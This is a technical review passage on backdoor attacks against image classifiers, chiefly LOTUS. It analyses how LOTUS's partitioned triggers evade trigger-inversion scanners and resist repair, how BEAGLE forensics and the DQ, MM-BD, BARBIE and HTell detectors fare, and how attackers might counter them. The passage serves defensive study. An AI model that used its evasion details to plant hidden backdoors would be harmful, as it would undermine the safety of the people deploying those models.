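The result for Spectral Signatures is harder to interpret because half of the images were stamped. The method scores each image by its squared distance from the average, which singles out stamped images only if they are a minority. Suppose stamped and clean images form two tight groups ten units apart. With 950 clean and 50 stamped images, the average lies 0.5 units from the clean group and 9.5 from the stamped one, giving scores of 0.25 and 90.25. With 400 of each, the average lies halfway and every image scores 25, so the scores overlap completely even though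 the groups are separate. If Cheng and colleagues took the average over all 800 images, the overlap is weak evidence of how well LOTUS hides its stamped images.

Their explanation is that LOTUS learns a complex mapping from partitions to triggers, which makes the activations for stamped images resemble those for ordinary ones. As further evidence, they offer heat maps made with GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. The maps highlight the trigger for BadNets and Dynamic, but for LOTUS they highlight much the same areas as in a clean model. The patch must still influence the LOTUS model, because adding it changes the prediction from the victim class to the target. An analyst who relied on these maps to examine captured images might therefore overlook the patch, but there are only a handful of examples.

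### Repair with 5% of the training data

Cheng and colleagues tested four repair methods on VGG11 models trained on CIFAR-10, using 5% of the training data, or 2,500 clean images. The table gives the attack success rate before and after each repair.

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 1.74% | 0.53% | 0.80% | 0.32% |
| Dynamic | 100.00% | 2.91% | 22.03% | 2.90% | 12.81% |
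| Input-aware | 99.65% | 2.78% | 0.17% | 2.29% | 1.98% |
| WaNet | 98.57% | 1.37% | 1.07% | 1.40% | 0.54% |
| ISSBA | 99.96% | 2.72% | 14.27% | 2.83% | 10.01% |
| LIRA | 100.00% | 2.19% | 12.14% | 2.32% | 37.91% |
| DFST | 99.97% | 22.86% | 21.61% | 24.66% | 36.17% |
| LOTUS | 93.80% | 46.90% | 44.90% | 42.30% | 34.90% |

After fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning or NAD, LOTUS keeps a far higher success rate than the other seven attacks. DFST comes second after fine-tuning and NAD, and Dynamic after Fine-Pruning, each with roughly half LOTUS's success rate. Most of the sample-specific attacks fall below 3% after plain fine-tuning, which fits the earlier argument that retraining tends to erase faint triggers.

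Cheng and colleagues write that LOTUS outperforms all other attacks, but against ANP, LIRA keeps 37.91% and DFST 36.17%, compared with 34.90% for LOTUS. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so sampling alone makes the LOTUS figure uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and the three attacks are best regarded as tied.

LOTUS's resilience to backdoor removal was also fairly modest. Fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate by exactly half, and ANP cut it by 63%. The attacker would still succeed on at least one stamped image in three, which is far too many for a safety-critical system. The repairs also lowered the LOTUS model's accuracy on clean images, by only 0.40 points with Fine-Pruning and by 3.40 to 3.93 points with the other three methods.

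Cheng and colleagues suggest that LOTUS survives better because the link between partitions and triggers is hard to unlearn, as the partitions rest on natural features that the model also needs for its ordinary work. The table shows that neither visible patches nor training on near misses is enough, since BadNets uses visible patches and falls to 1.74% after fine-tuning, while the input-aware attack trains on near misses and falls to 2.78%. The table cannot show how much trigger focusing contributes, because the researchers did not repair the models they had trained with plain or adversarial poisoning.

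The LOTUS paper tested two further repair methods separately. I-BAU repeatedly searches for a change to the images that fools the model, then trains the model to resist it. ARGD builds on NAD and also transfers the relations between attention maps in different layers. I-BAU reduced LOTUS's ASR to 38.60% and ARGD reduced it to 31.30%, the lowest of LOTUS's six results. The only other attack in this comparison was WaNet, which fell to 9.21% and 1.39%. WaNet was also among the easiest attacks to remove in the first table, so doing better than it is weak evidence that LOTUS resists removal. LIRA or DFST would have been a better comparison.

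Cheng and colleagues state that they used ResNet18 for the I-BAU and ARGD tests, but they most likely used the same VGG11 models as before. The accuracy and ASR before repair match the VGG11 figures to two decimal places for both LOTUS and WaNet. The ResNet18 LOTUS models elsewhere in the paper also have a benign accuracy of about 95%, rather than the 91.54% in these tests.

### Other attacks that survive repair

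The seven comparison attacks do not include the hardest ones to remove. A few months later, *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author, tested 14 attacks against several repair methods on CIFAR-10, again with 5% of the training data but with ResNet18. The 14 included Reflection, a 2020 attack whose trigger is a faint reflection, and Adap-Blend, which is related to the Adaptive-Patch attack and lays a whole image over the original.

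| Attack and network | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS, VGG11 | 93.80% | 46.90% | 44.90% | 42.30% | 34.90% |
| Reflection, ResNet18 | 99.33% | 74.77% | 84.51% | 52.97% | 93.28% |
| Adap-Blend, ResNet18 | 82.80% | 48.76% | 31.36% | 49.50% | 69.51% |

Reflection kept more of its success than LOTUS after every one of the four repairs, and Adap-Blend did so after three. The networks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it weakens the case that LOTUS is exceptionally resilient. Neither attack splits a class into partitions, so an attack can evidently survive repair without splitting.

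The LOTUS paper reports different results for Adap-Blend. Cheng and colleagues reproduced the attack on ResNet18 with an ASR above 99%, and report that Neural Cleanse detected it and Fine-Pruning cut the ASR below 10%. The version in the table had a lower initial ASR but was harder to remove, with its ASR falling from 82.80% to 31.36%. The two teams presumably configured the attack differently.

Results for the same attack can vary widely between networks. Fine-Pruning cut the input-aware attack's success rate to 0.17% on VGG11 but only to 82.20% on ResNet18. Cheng, Shen and colleagues also found that small changes to the settings of Fine-Pruning, NAD and ANP could considerably change their results. The LOTUS figures come from one network, one dataset and each method's original settings, so they are a weak guide to how well a tuned repair could work.

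The repair method that Cheng, Shen and colleagues propose, UNIT, caps how active each neuron can become. A stamped image often drives some neurons to much higher values than any clean image does, so a cap can weaken the trigger without removing the neuron. The program starts with loose caps based on clean images and then tightens them by minimising

L + α · Σ σₖ

where L is the classification loss on clean images, σₖ is the cap on neuron k, and α sets the pressure to tighten. After each step, the program doubles α if accuracy has dropped by no more than two percentage points and halves it otherwise. UNIT cut Reflection to 6.63% and Adap-Blend to 15.03%.

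UNIT also worked against a label-specific version of BadNets trained with cover samples. The attack succeeded on about 98% of victim-class images before the repair and on at most 4.40% after it. The researchers argue that a backdoor that relies on ordinary features still needs fairly high activations to change the model's prediction. The same argument might apply to LOTUS, which they did not test, but each of its four triggers works in combination with features of the image, so each may need less extra activation than a single trigger for the whole class.

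### What a higher success rate costs the attacker

LOTUS starts with a success rate of 93.80%, while the attacks it is compared with reach nearly 100%. Cheng and colleagues present this as a trade-off for resilience and test the idea with a relaxed variant, the VGG11 model described earlier, which gives slightly less weight to the dynamic loss.

| VGG11 model | ASR before ANP | ASR after ANP | Accuracy before ANP | Accuracy after ANP |
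|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LOTUS | 93.80% | 34.90% | 91.54% | 88.14% |
| Relaxed LOTUS | 98.20% | 27.97% | 91.76% | 90.10% |

The relaxed backdoor worked better than the standard version at first, but ANP weakened it more, leaving 28% of its original success compared with 37% for the standard version. ANP also reduced accuracy less on the relaxed model, by 1.66 points instead of 3.40. If the defender had accepted the same accuracy loss on both models, ANP might have removed even more of the relaxed backdoor.

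A likely reason is that the dynamic loss makes the patch insufficient on its own. The model has to match the patch to the features of the image's group, and the neurons that recognise those features also help it classify clean images. With less weight on this loss, the model can rely more on neurons that detect only the patch, and ANP can remove those with little effect on accuracy. The dynamic loss probably also lowers the attack's success rate even before ANP is applied, because the model sometimes places an image in the wrong group and ignores a trigger that should have worked.

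This result comes from one pair of models and one repair method, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues also give no scanner score for the relaxed variant. If its triggers work more often on other partitions, its class-wide ASR would rise, and the attacker might lose some evasiveness along with the resilience.

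## 2022–2024: Defenders who hold captured attack inputs or guess the partitions

The scanners that missed LOTUS had only clean images. But an attacker who uses a backdoor has to show the model stamped images, and someone may save a few of them. Ten saved images of stop signs that a model classified as "speed limit" would give the defender real examples of the coloured squares. The defender would also know that each sign belongs to one of the attacker's secret groups.

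Before LOTUS, researchers had developed two kinds of backdoor forensics that start from captured images. One looks for the poisoned training data, and the other reconstructs the trigger.

### Tracing an attack back to the training data

In 2022 Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues presented Poison Forensics, which traces a successful attack back to the training images that caused it. In the BEAGLE paper, Cheng and colleagues describe the main task of Poison Forensics as separating poisoned data from clean data when the defender has the whole training set. *UTrace* (2024) deals with poisoning forensics in private collaborative learning, where several parties train a model together without sharing their data.

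Roughly, an image is responsible for an error if the error would not have happened without it and others like it. Suppose a model classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". If the training set had not included the mislabelled stop signs with yellow squares, the model would have classified the sign correctly. Leaving out the same number of ordinary yield signs would have made no difference. A defender can't retrain the model for every subset of 39,209 traffic signs, so a practical method has to test groups of images and estimate the effect of removing them.

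This approach doesn't help against LOTUS as Cheng and colleagues designed it, because the attacker trains the model and keeps the data. An attacker might be able to carry out LOTUS just by adding training data, since all its losses are ordinary classification losses on labelled images. Even then, tracing a captured sign from group 1 might turn up only the mislabelled images from group 1. The correctly labelled counterexamples would be even harder to trace, because removing them would make the triggers work on more images.

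### How BEAGLE separates a picture from its trigger

BEAGLE needs no training data. All ten people who wrote the LOTUS paper had already worked on BEAGLE. Cheng and colleagues modelled it on how investigators handle attacks on ordinary software, which is to study a few malicious inputs, find the flaw and then write a scanner for similar flaws elsewhere.

In this scenario, users notice odd misclassifications and send an analyst the model, ten of the misclassified images and about 100 clean ones. The analyst knows the victim and target classes and has a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images.

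For a patch, the stamping formula is x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p, and the analyst has only x'. Reversing the formula gives

x = (x' − m·p) / (1 − m)

For the earlier pixel with m = 0.25, this is (90 − 0.25·240)/0.75 = 40, the original value. But the analyst doesn't know m or p. Ten images with the same trigger give ten equations for each pixel value but twelve unknowns: ten clean values, one pattern value and one mask value. Where m = 1, a solid sticker has replaced the original pixel, so the formula divides by zero.

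The GAN and the backdoored model provide the missing information. The GAN limits the reconstruction to realistic images, and the model shows whether a candidate trigger works. BEAGLE uses them in a cycle:

1. The program starts with a rough trigger and removes it from the captured image, which leaves a noisy picture x̂.
2. The GAN produces a realistic image x̃ that resembles x̂.
3. The program removes x̃ from the captured image and takes what is left as its new estimate of the trigger.
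4. It stamps this trigger on x̃ and on the separate clean images, and checks the model's answers.
5. It adjusts the picture and the trigger to reduce a combined loss, then repeats the cycle.

Let T̃ be the recovered trigger, c a separate clean image, v the victim class and t the target class. The loss has a classification part and a reconstruction part:

L(F_Θ(T̃(x̃)), t) + L(F_Θ(T̃(c)), t) + L(F_Θ(x̃), v)

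+ α · [LPIPS(x̂, x̃) + ‖x' − T̃(x̃)‖]

The first two terms train the trigger to send both the reconstructed picture and other clean images to the target class. The third keeps the reconstructed picture in the victim class. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and here it keeps the GAN's picture close to the noisy one. The last term requires that stamping the recovered trigger on the reconstructed picture reproduces the captured image. Cheng and colleagues set α to 100. For one attack, raising α to 100,000 lowered the recovered trigger's success rate from 98% to 82%.

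Warps and filters need a different formula. BEAGLE computes each new pixel value as a weighted sum of the nine original values in a 3×3 window around it, plus a constant. A filter that brightens everything by a fifth has a weight of 1.2 at the centre of each window and 0 elsewhere, while a shift by one pixel has a weight of 1 on a neighbour. A 32×32 colour image needs 30,720 adjustable weights and constants, enough to fit almost anything, so BEAGLE also penalises differences between nearby windows.

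The analyst doesn't know in advance which formula applies, so BEAGLE tries both for a few steps and keeps the one whose trigger works better on the clean images.

### From recovered triggers to a scanner

A recovered trigger rarely works on another model, where the attacker may have used a different shape, colour or position. BEAGLE therefore looks for what several attacks have in common. It describes each recovered patch by its size, position and pattern, and each transformation by its weights. It then groups similar triggers with standard clustering methods and records the mean and standard deviation of each feature within a cluster.

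The scanner is an ordinary trigger inversion with an extra penalty:

0 if μ − 1.04σ ≤ f ≤ μ + 1.04σ, and δ·|f − μ| otherwise

Here δ sets the strength of the penalty. If the feature follows a normal distribution, the middle 70% of values incur no penalty. In one set of traffic-sign models, the recovered patches averaged about 1,317 pixels, or 2.6% of the image, and the scanner penalised sizes outside roughly 1,033 to 1,600 pixels. Neural Cleanse always favours a smaller mask, whereas BEAGLE's range can exclude both tiny adversarial patterns and large natural features, two common sources of false alarms.

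### What captured inputs added

Cheng and colleagues tested BEAGLE on 2,532 models covering 22 network architectures, six datasets and ten attacks, and compared it with nine other methods across their experiments. Of these models, 2,112 came from two rounds of TrojAI.

A smaller comparison used 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones for each of several attacks. BEAGLE had already analysed three other backdoored models for each attack. The table gives the share of models each method classified correctly.

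| Method | Universal patch | Label-specific patch | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| Recovered triggers, stamped directly | 60% | 55% | 83% | 80% | 58% |
| BEAGLE's scanner | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse did little better than chance on label-specific patches. Much of BEAGLE's advantage over it may be unrelated to captured inputs, because ABS also had none and reached 83% by searching every pair of classes separately. BEAGLE's scanner classified about three more of the 40 models correctly than ABS did. Its advantage over ABS was much larger for filters and warps, where knowing the type of trigger changes what a scanner should search for.

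The larger TrojAI tests also suggest that BEAGLE mainly replaces manual tuning. One round had 276 models with patch backdoors, some universal and some label-specific, and 552 clean models. ABS found 28 of the backdoors with its original settings and 211 after its developers tuned it using details released by the organisers. With BEAGLE's penalty, ABS found 233, but it raised 28 false alarms, compared with 14 for the hand-tuned version.

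The triggers BEAGLE recovered worked on 96% of images on average across the attacks and datasets tested, compared with 45% for those recovered by Februus, an earlier method. Unlike BEAGLE, Februus uses GradCAM heat maps to find the trigger and cuts out the highlighted area, so it would probably struggle with LOTUS, whose triggers hardly show up on such maps.

Recovered triggers also helped repair backdoored models. Cheng and colleagues stamped them on clean CIFAR-10 images, kept the correct labels and retrained each model with 1% of the original training data. The average attack success rate over ten attacks fell from 99.3% to 4.8%. NAD and ANP left it at about 12.5%, and plain fine-tuning left it at 28.4%.

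These benefits are limited to the kinds of attack that BEAGLE has analysed. In a test on 20 models with WaNet backdoors, its patch scanner detected none and its filter scanner detected two.

### Attackers who know about BEAGLE

Cheng and colleagues also tested three ways an attacker might interfere with the analysis.

The first attacker runs BEAGLE on the backdoored model, stamps the recovered trigger on clean images and retrains the model to classify them correctly. The attacker wants the backdoor to respond to the real trigger but not to the recovered one. For most attacks, the two triggers were too similar for this to work well. With WaNet, the success rate of the recovered trigger fell from 90% to 61%, but that of the real trigger also fell, from 99% to 64%.

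Cheng and colleagues conclude that the countermeasure is ineffective whenever it hurts BEAGLE, but two of their results don't quite fit that conclusion. For SIG, an attack that adds faint stripes, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 21%, while the real trigger still worked 57% of the time. For DFST, the recovered trigger's success rate dropped from 92% to 77%, while the real trigger's stayed at 99.6%.

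The second attacker includes adversarial examples, which reach the target class without any trigger, among the ten captured inputs. These might cause BEAGLE to reconstruct the wrong trigger. But even when five of the ten were adversarial examples, the recovered triggers worked on 81% to 93% of clean images for the three attacks tested. Adversarial examples have no pattern in common, so they don't bias the reconstruction in a consistent way.

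The third attacker plants several backdoors in one model, which breaks BEAGLE's assumption that all the captured inputs exploit the same one. If the backdoors have different target classes, the analyst can sort the inputs by the class the model assigns them. In the harder test, a patch, a filter and a warp all led to the same class, and BEAGLE received four patched inputs, three filtered ones and three warped ones. It fitted one patch to all ten, and that patch worked on 91.7% of images on average. The resulting scanner separated ten backdoored models from ten clean ones without error.

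This last test is the closest to LOTUS, which also has several triggers for one target. But in an ordinary model with three backdoors, an accurate reconstruction of any one trigger will work on most clean images. In a LOTUS model, the same reconstruction will work on about a third of the victim class, and one that mixes two triggers will hardly work.

### Guessing the partitions

A defender without captured inputs could try to guess how the attacker divided the class. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the LOTUS paper on one ResNet18 model for CIFAR-10 with four partitions. They assumed the defender knew the victim class and the number of partitions, and ran Neural Cleanse on one group of images at a time. An anomaly index above 2 counts as a detection.

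| How the defender grouped the images | Anomaly index for each group | Best overlap with a true partition |
|---|---|---|
| True partitions | 2.587, 1.985, 2.366, 2.841 | 100% |
| K-means on the images | 1.178, 0.858, 0.691, 0.832 | 47% |
| K-means on internal features | 1.358, 0.699, 1.387, 0.905 | 67% |
| Half from partition 1, half from 2 | 1.316 | 50% |
| Half from partition 3, half from 4 | 0.823 | 50% |
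| Equal parts of all four | 1.041 | 25% |
| Random selection | 1.019 | 27% |

With the true partitions, three of the four searches crossed the threshold and the fourth just missed it. None of the other groupings produced a detection. The model and the scanner did not change, so hiding the partitions apparently protected this backdoor from Neural Cleanse.

The test includes no clean model for comparison. Dividing the images into smaller, more uniform groups might raise the index for a clean model too, which would make the three detections weaker evidence of a backdoor. The low scores for mixed groups make this less likely but don't rule it out, since a mixed group isn't uniform.

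There is also a wide gap between the best guess, at 67% overlap, and the true partitions. In the similar model with known success rates, the right trigger worked on 91.4% of its own partition and 14.15% of the others. For a group with 67% of its images from one partition, that trigger would flip about

0.67 × 91.4% + 0.33 × 14.15% ≈ 66%

At 90% overlap it would flip about 84%. Cheng and colleagues tested nothing in between, so it is unclear how good a guess has to be.

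They attribute the defender's poor guesses to the attacker's surrogate classifier, whose groups differ from those K-means finds. Their defender ran K-means but didn't train a surrogate. A defender could instead copy the attacker's whole procedure, starting from the same publicly available encoder. This might match the attacker's groups better, although the defender would need enough training data, and K-means can produce different groups from different starting points.

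A defender could also draw many small groups of images at random and hope that one comes from a single partition. With four equal partitions, the chance for a group of k images is (1/4)^(k − 1), or 1 in 256 for five images, so the search would be slow but not impossible. But a small pattern may flip five images even in a clean model, so the defender would probably get many false alarms.

### Does splitting the trigger defeat forensics?

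In the LOTUS paper, Cheng and colleagues cite BEAGLE but do not report testing LOTUS against it. BEAGLE's performance against LOTUS is therefore an open question, though the designs of the two methods suggest where BEAGLE would have trouble.

The captured inputs would usually carry different triggers. If the attacker chooses ten victim-class images at random and the partitions are equal in size, all four triggers appear among them about 78% of the time. The chance that all ten carry the same trigger is about 1 in 260,000. So BEAGLE would usually be fitting one trigger to a set of images that contains four.

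The loss would also penalise a true LOTUS trigger, because its second term requires the recovered trigger to work on separate clean images, and a LOTUS trigger fails on most of the victim class. None of the ten main attacks in BEAGLE's evaluation was designed to confine its triggers to hidden parts of a class. In a supplementary test, a single recovered transformation worked on 91% of clean images even for LIRA, which computes its noise from each image.

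An analyst could get around both problems fairly easily. LOTUS's default triggers are solid patches in different places, so a person could sort the captured images by eye, though this would be harder if the attacker used four subtle filters instead. Each group would contain one trigger and images from one partition. The groups would be small, but in BEAGLE's tests two captured images were enough to recover a BadNets patch that worked 99% of the time. The analyst could also drop the second term of the loss, or test the trigger only on the pictures reconstructed from the captured images.

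A defender who has the triggers could use the model to find the partitions by stamping each trigger on a clean stop sign and seeing which ones change the answer. Based on the success rates that Cheng and colleagues measured, 64% of the images that trigger 1 flips come from partition 1. Many of the others would also respond to their own trigger, so the defender can discard any image that more than one trigger flips. If the outcomes for different triggers are independent, about 93% of the images that respond only to trigger 1 come from partition 1, far better than the 67% overlap from guessing. Independence is doubtful, though, because some images are probably easy to flip with any trigger.

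This knowledge could help repair the model. The LOTUS attacker trains the model to output "stop" in every case except when a single trigger appears on its own partition. Retraining with each recovered trigger on the whole class, always labeled "stop", would add the missing examples of triggers on their own partitions with the correct label. This may therefore work better than the general repairs that Cheng and colleagues tried, but the published results don't show whether it does.

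Finding other LOTUS models looks much harder. BEAGLE's summary of an attack describes what the triggers look like but not which images they work on. A scanner built from LOTUS patches would search for patches of about the right size and position, but it would still look for a single patch that flips the whole batch. Even a perfect copy of a LOTUS trigger would fall far short of the success rate that ABS requires. Lowering that threshold to 30% would catch such triggers but would also flag natural features like deer antlers.

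An experiment could test these expectations separately. Researchers would give BEAGLE ten captured inputs from each of several LOTUS models, once in mixed order and once sorted by trigger, and measure:

- how often each recovered trigger works on its own partition and on the others
- how often the attack still succeeds after retraining with the recovered triggers
- the scanner's true and false positive rates on new LOTUS models, with different patches and partitions, mixed with clean ones.

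Repeating the measurements on models with a single label-specific patch would show how much of any failure comes from splitting the class. Captured inputs may be enough to repair the attacked model but not to find other models like it. The analyst would also have to obtain those inputs. LOTUS's stamped images got past STRIP, so the first evidence might have to come from a person who notices a coloured square on a misclassified sign.

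## 2025–2026: Scanners that do not reconstruct the trigger

LOTUS evades trigger inversion because no single pattern flips most of the victim class. But all four of its triggers lead to the same target class, and training the model on them may leave traces in how it treats that class. Some scanners look for these traces instead of trying to reconstruct the trigger.

Two of these scanners, DQ and MM-BD, are older than LOTUS, but Cheng and colleagues did not include them in their tests. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested DQ, MM-BD, a newer method called BARBIE, and their own detector, HTell, on LOTUS models. Only HTell caught nearly all of the models with few false alarms.

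### DQ: average weights in the last layer

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features h, and the last layer computes a raw score for each class i:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for class i, and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out how poisoned training affects these weights. Each training step changes wᵢ by a multiple of

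(yᵢ − pᵢ) · h

where yᵢ is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability the model currently gives that class. The bracket is positive only for images labelled i. The features in most networks cannot be negative, so images labelled "speed limit" push the weights for that class up and all other images push them down. In a clean model, only real speed limit signs push them up. A universal backdoor adds stamped signs from the 42 other classes, and the average weight for "speed limit" ends up unusually high.

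DQ computes the average weight for each class and then measures how far the largest stands out:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

If the averages range from 0.01 to 0.10 and the second largest is 0.03, Q is 0.07/0.09, or about 0.78. For a model with eight classes, a Q above 0.468 marks an outlier at 90% confidence.

Fields and colleagues tested 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI. For solid-coloured patches, one threshold missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For image filters, the paper gives inconsistent miss rates at a 9% false alarm rate, 2% in the text and 16.3% in a table.

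Fields and colleagues state that the argument behind DQ requires a trigger that works on every class. Reese and colleagues describe the signature as a mark of universal triggers, which force the target class to accept a much wider range of features than other classes do. In a LOTUS model, only stamped stop signs push the "speed limit" weights up, while the counterexamples, which carry the same squares but have other labels, push them down. The signature can be absent for other reasons. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) found no such shift in fully fine-tuned models that classify computer code.

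### MM-BD: the largest possible margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look for a class that the model can be unusually sure of. For each class c, their program searches for the image x that gives the largest margin over every other class:

r_c = max over x of [z_c(x) − largest other score]

The search starts from 30 images of random noise and needs no clean data. Unlike trigger inversion, it does not have to find one pattern that works on a whole batch.

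A simplified linear model shows why a backdoor might raise this margin. Suppose training makes every image score at least τ higher for its labelled class than for any other. A plain stop sign then scores at least τ higher for "stop" than for "speed limit", while one with the trigger, a yellow square, scores at least τ higher for "speed limit" than for "stop". Because the model is linear, the square alone must account for this change of at least 2τ. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that real networks behave similarly because they overfit to a pattern that appears unchanged in every poisoned image.

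To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, the program fits a probability distribution H₀ to the margins of the other classes and computes

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1)

where K is the number of classes and H₀(r_max) is the probability that an ordinary class has a margin no larger than r_max. With ten classes and a probability of 0.999, p is about 0.009, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the scanner flags the model. With a probability of 0.99, p is about 0.086 and the model passes.

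On CIFAR-10, this test detected 91.3% of backdoored models but also flagged 11.3% of clean ones, more than the intended 5%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that nine margins are too few to fit the distribution accurately. MM-BD also detected eight of ten models backdoored with the input-aware attack and all ten backdoored with WaNet. Both attacks evade Neural Cleanse.

MM-BD detected attacks with a single victim class at rates between 76.7% and 90% for five kinds of trigger, but these results may not carry over to LOTUS. The attacks used ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker stamps and relabels images from one class. Tang and colleagues found that a trigger trained this way often works on other classes too unless the attacker adds cover samples. MM-BD also detected all three models made with an attack that uses several patterns, but those patterns reinforce one another, whereas LOTUS's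 triggers cancel out when combined.

### BARBIE: which features dominate

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, compare classes by mixing their features. Let v_b and v_k be the features of images from classes b and k. The relative competition score is the smallest share β of v_k that makes the model classify the mixture

(1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k

as class k. If a mixture of 70% stop sign and 30% yield sign is just enough for the answer "yield", the score is 0.3. A high score means that class b is hard to displace.

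In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the average scores were about 0.5. With a universal backdoor, the target class's average rose to 0.65 because the features of stamped images dominate others. With a label-specific backdoor, the victim class's average fell to 0.32 because the trigger can easily displace that class's features. The drop in the victim class's score is useful against LOTUS because it does not depend on the trigger working on other classes.

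These measurements used real stamped images. The scanner has no such images, so it searches for artificial features that the model assigns to each class and checks whether the resulting scores fall outside the range for clean models. Zhang and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 models and 14 attacks, and report more detections and fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with.

### HTell: random vectors in the prediction head

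HTell divides a model into a backbone, which produces features, and a head, which turns them into class probabilities. The head is often the final linear layer but can have several layers. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class. Random points should then land in that region more often, or close enough to it to raise the target's probability.

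1. The program passes 32 images of random noise through the backbone to see what range of values the features take.
2. It generates N random vectors, called probes. For features that cannot be negative, it draws values evenly between 0 and 1. For features that can be, it uses a normal distribution centred on zero and wide enough to cover the observed range.
3. It feeds the probes directly into the head and averages the probabilities for each class.
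4. If the highest average exceeds a threshold τ, it flags the model and names that class as the target.

In symbols, with pₙᵢ as the probability of class i for probe n, the average is

rᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ pₙᵢ

For one network, PreactResNet18, the program replaces the average with √(Σₙ pₙᵢ²), which gives more weight to probes with a strong response.

An invented head has three classes and three features. In the clean version, each class has a weight of 2 on its own feature and 0 on the others. In the backdoored version, "speed limit" also has a weight of 1 on the other two features. Both versions correctly classify a plain stop sign, which has features (1, 0, 0). The table gives the probabilities of "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", in that order.

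| Probe | Clean head | Backdoored head |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.57, 0.26, 0.17 | 0.41, 0.18, 0.41 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.17, 0.57, 0.26 | 0.12, 0.40, 0.48 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.26, 0.17, 0.57 | 0.17, 0.12, 0.71 |
| Average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.53 |

With a threshold of 0.45, HTell would pass the first head and flag the second.

DQ would also detect this change, because the average weight for "speed limit" has risen. But suppose the attacker's training had left the weights unchanged and given "speed limit" a bias of 1. The average weights would be the same for all three classes, so DQ would find nothing, while the average probability of "speed limit" on these probes would still be 0.54. Yu and colleagues make the same point about real models, where a backdoor may change the bias, the overall size of the weights or only a few weights.

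HTell does not search for anything, so it took only about 13 milliseconds per model, whereas Neural Cleanse needed more than 24 hours for a large model with 200 classes. In tests on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell had a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11%.

### The LOTUS test

Yu and colleagues trained LOTUS models with ResNet18 and VGG11, using each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 12 of the GTSRB classes as the target. They compared the resulting 44 backdoored models with 44 clean ones. They ran a second test of the same size with ResNet20 and VGG16 on Adaptive-Patch, which spreads several faint patches over its training images. The table adds up the results over both datasets and both networks.

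| Scanner | LOTUS models flagged | Clean models flagged | Adaptive-Patch models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
| MM-BD | 0 of 44 | 2 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 8 of 44 |
| BARBIE | 44 of 44 | 27 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 14 of 44 |
| HTell | 43 of 44 | 2 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

HTell also named the right target class for all 43 LOTUS models it flagged. This is a much better result than any scanner achieved in the original LOTUS paper, and HTell did not need clean images, the victim class or the partitions. But its output is more limited, since it gives no information about the triggers or the images they work on. A user could reject a flagged model, but could not use the result to sort captured inputs or retrain the model with the triggers.

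DQ's failure seems to be due to LOTUS rather than to the networks. In another test by Yu and colleagues, DQ flagged 71 of 72 ResNet18 models with ordinary patches but only 4 of 22 with LOTUS. DQ probably misses LOTUS mainly because its derivation requires a trigger that works on images of any class, whereas LOTUS's triggers work on only one class. Yu and colleagues instead blame the complex changes that several different triggers cause. However, DQ caught almost all the models with Adaptive-Patch, which also uses several patches but works on images of any class. Testing DQ on TaCT, which has one trigger for one class, would help to separate the two explanations.

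MM-BD's failure to flag any LOTUS models is harder to interpret. On GTSRB with ResNet18, it flagged 31 of 40 models with ordinary patches and none of 12 with LOTUS, so LOTUS apparently made detection harder there. On CIFAR-10 with the same network, it flagged only 8 of 32 models with ordinary patches. At that rate, it would miss ten models in a row about 6% of the time even if LOTUS were no harder to detect.

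BARBIE caught every LOTUS model, but it also flagged 61% of the clean ones, which makes its verdict nearly useless here.

### How far to trust the comparison

The 43 detections in 44 models come from a preprint by HTell's developers. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from about 88% to nearly 100%, and the interval for the false positive rate runs from about 1% to 15%. A false positive rate near 15% would be a serious problem in a repository where most models are clean.

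HTell also needs more preparation than the term "data-free" suggests. Yu and colleagues calibrated the probes and thresholds on 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, choosing thresholds that caught as many backdoors as possible while flagging fewer than 5% of clean models. They do not break this set down by attack, so it is unclear whether it included LOTUS models. They also do not explain how they set the threshold for VGG11, which is missing from their list of architectures.

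The better choice of probe depends on the architecture. Switching from uniform to normal probes lowered the true positive rate from 99.1% to 81.3% on ResNet18 but raised it from 57.1% to 98.1% on PreactResNet18. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating for a new architecture may be difficult.

A defender who lacks a trusted set of models for calibration can instead use HTell to rank a collection of models from most to least suspicious. Yu and colleagues ranked mixtures of clean and backdoored models this way, with an average precision of at least 91% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on GTSRB. Average precision is 100% if every backdoored model ranks above every clean one.

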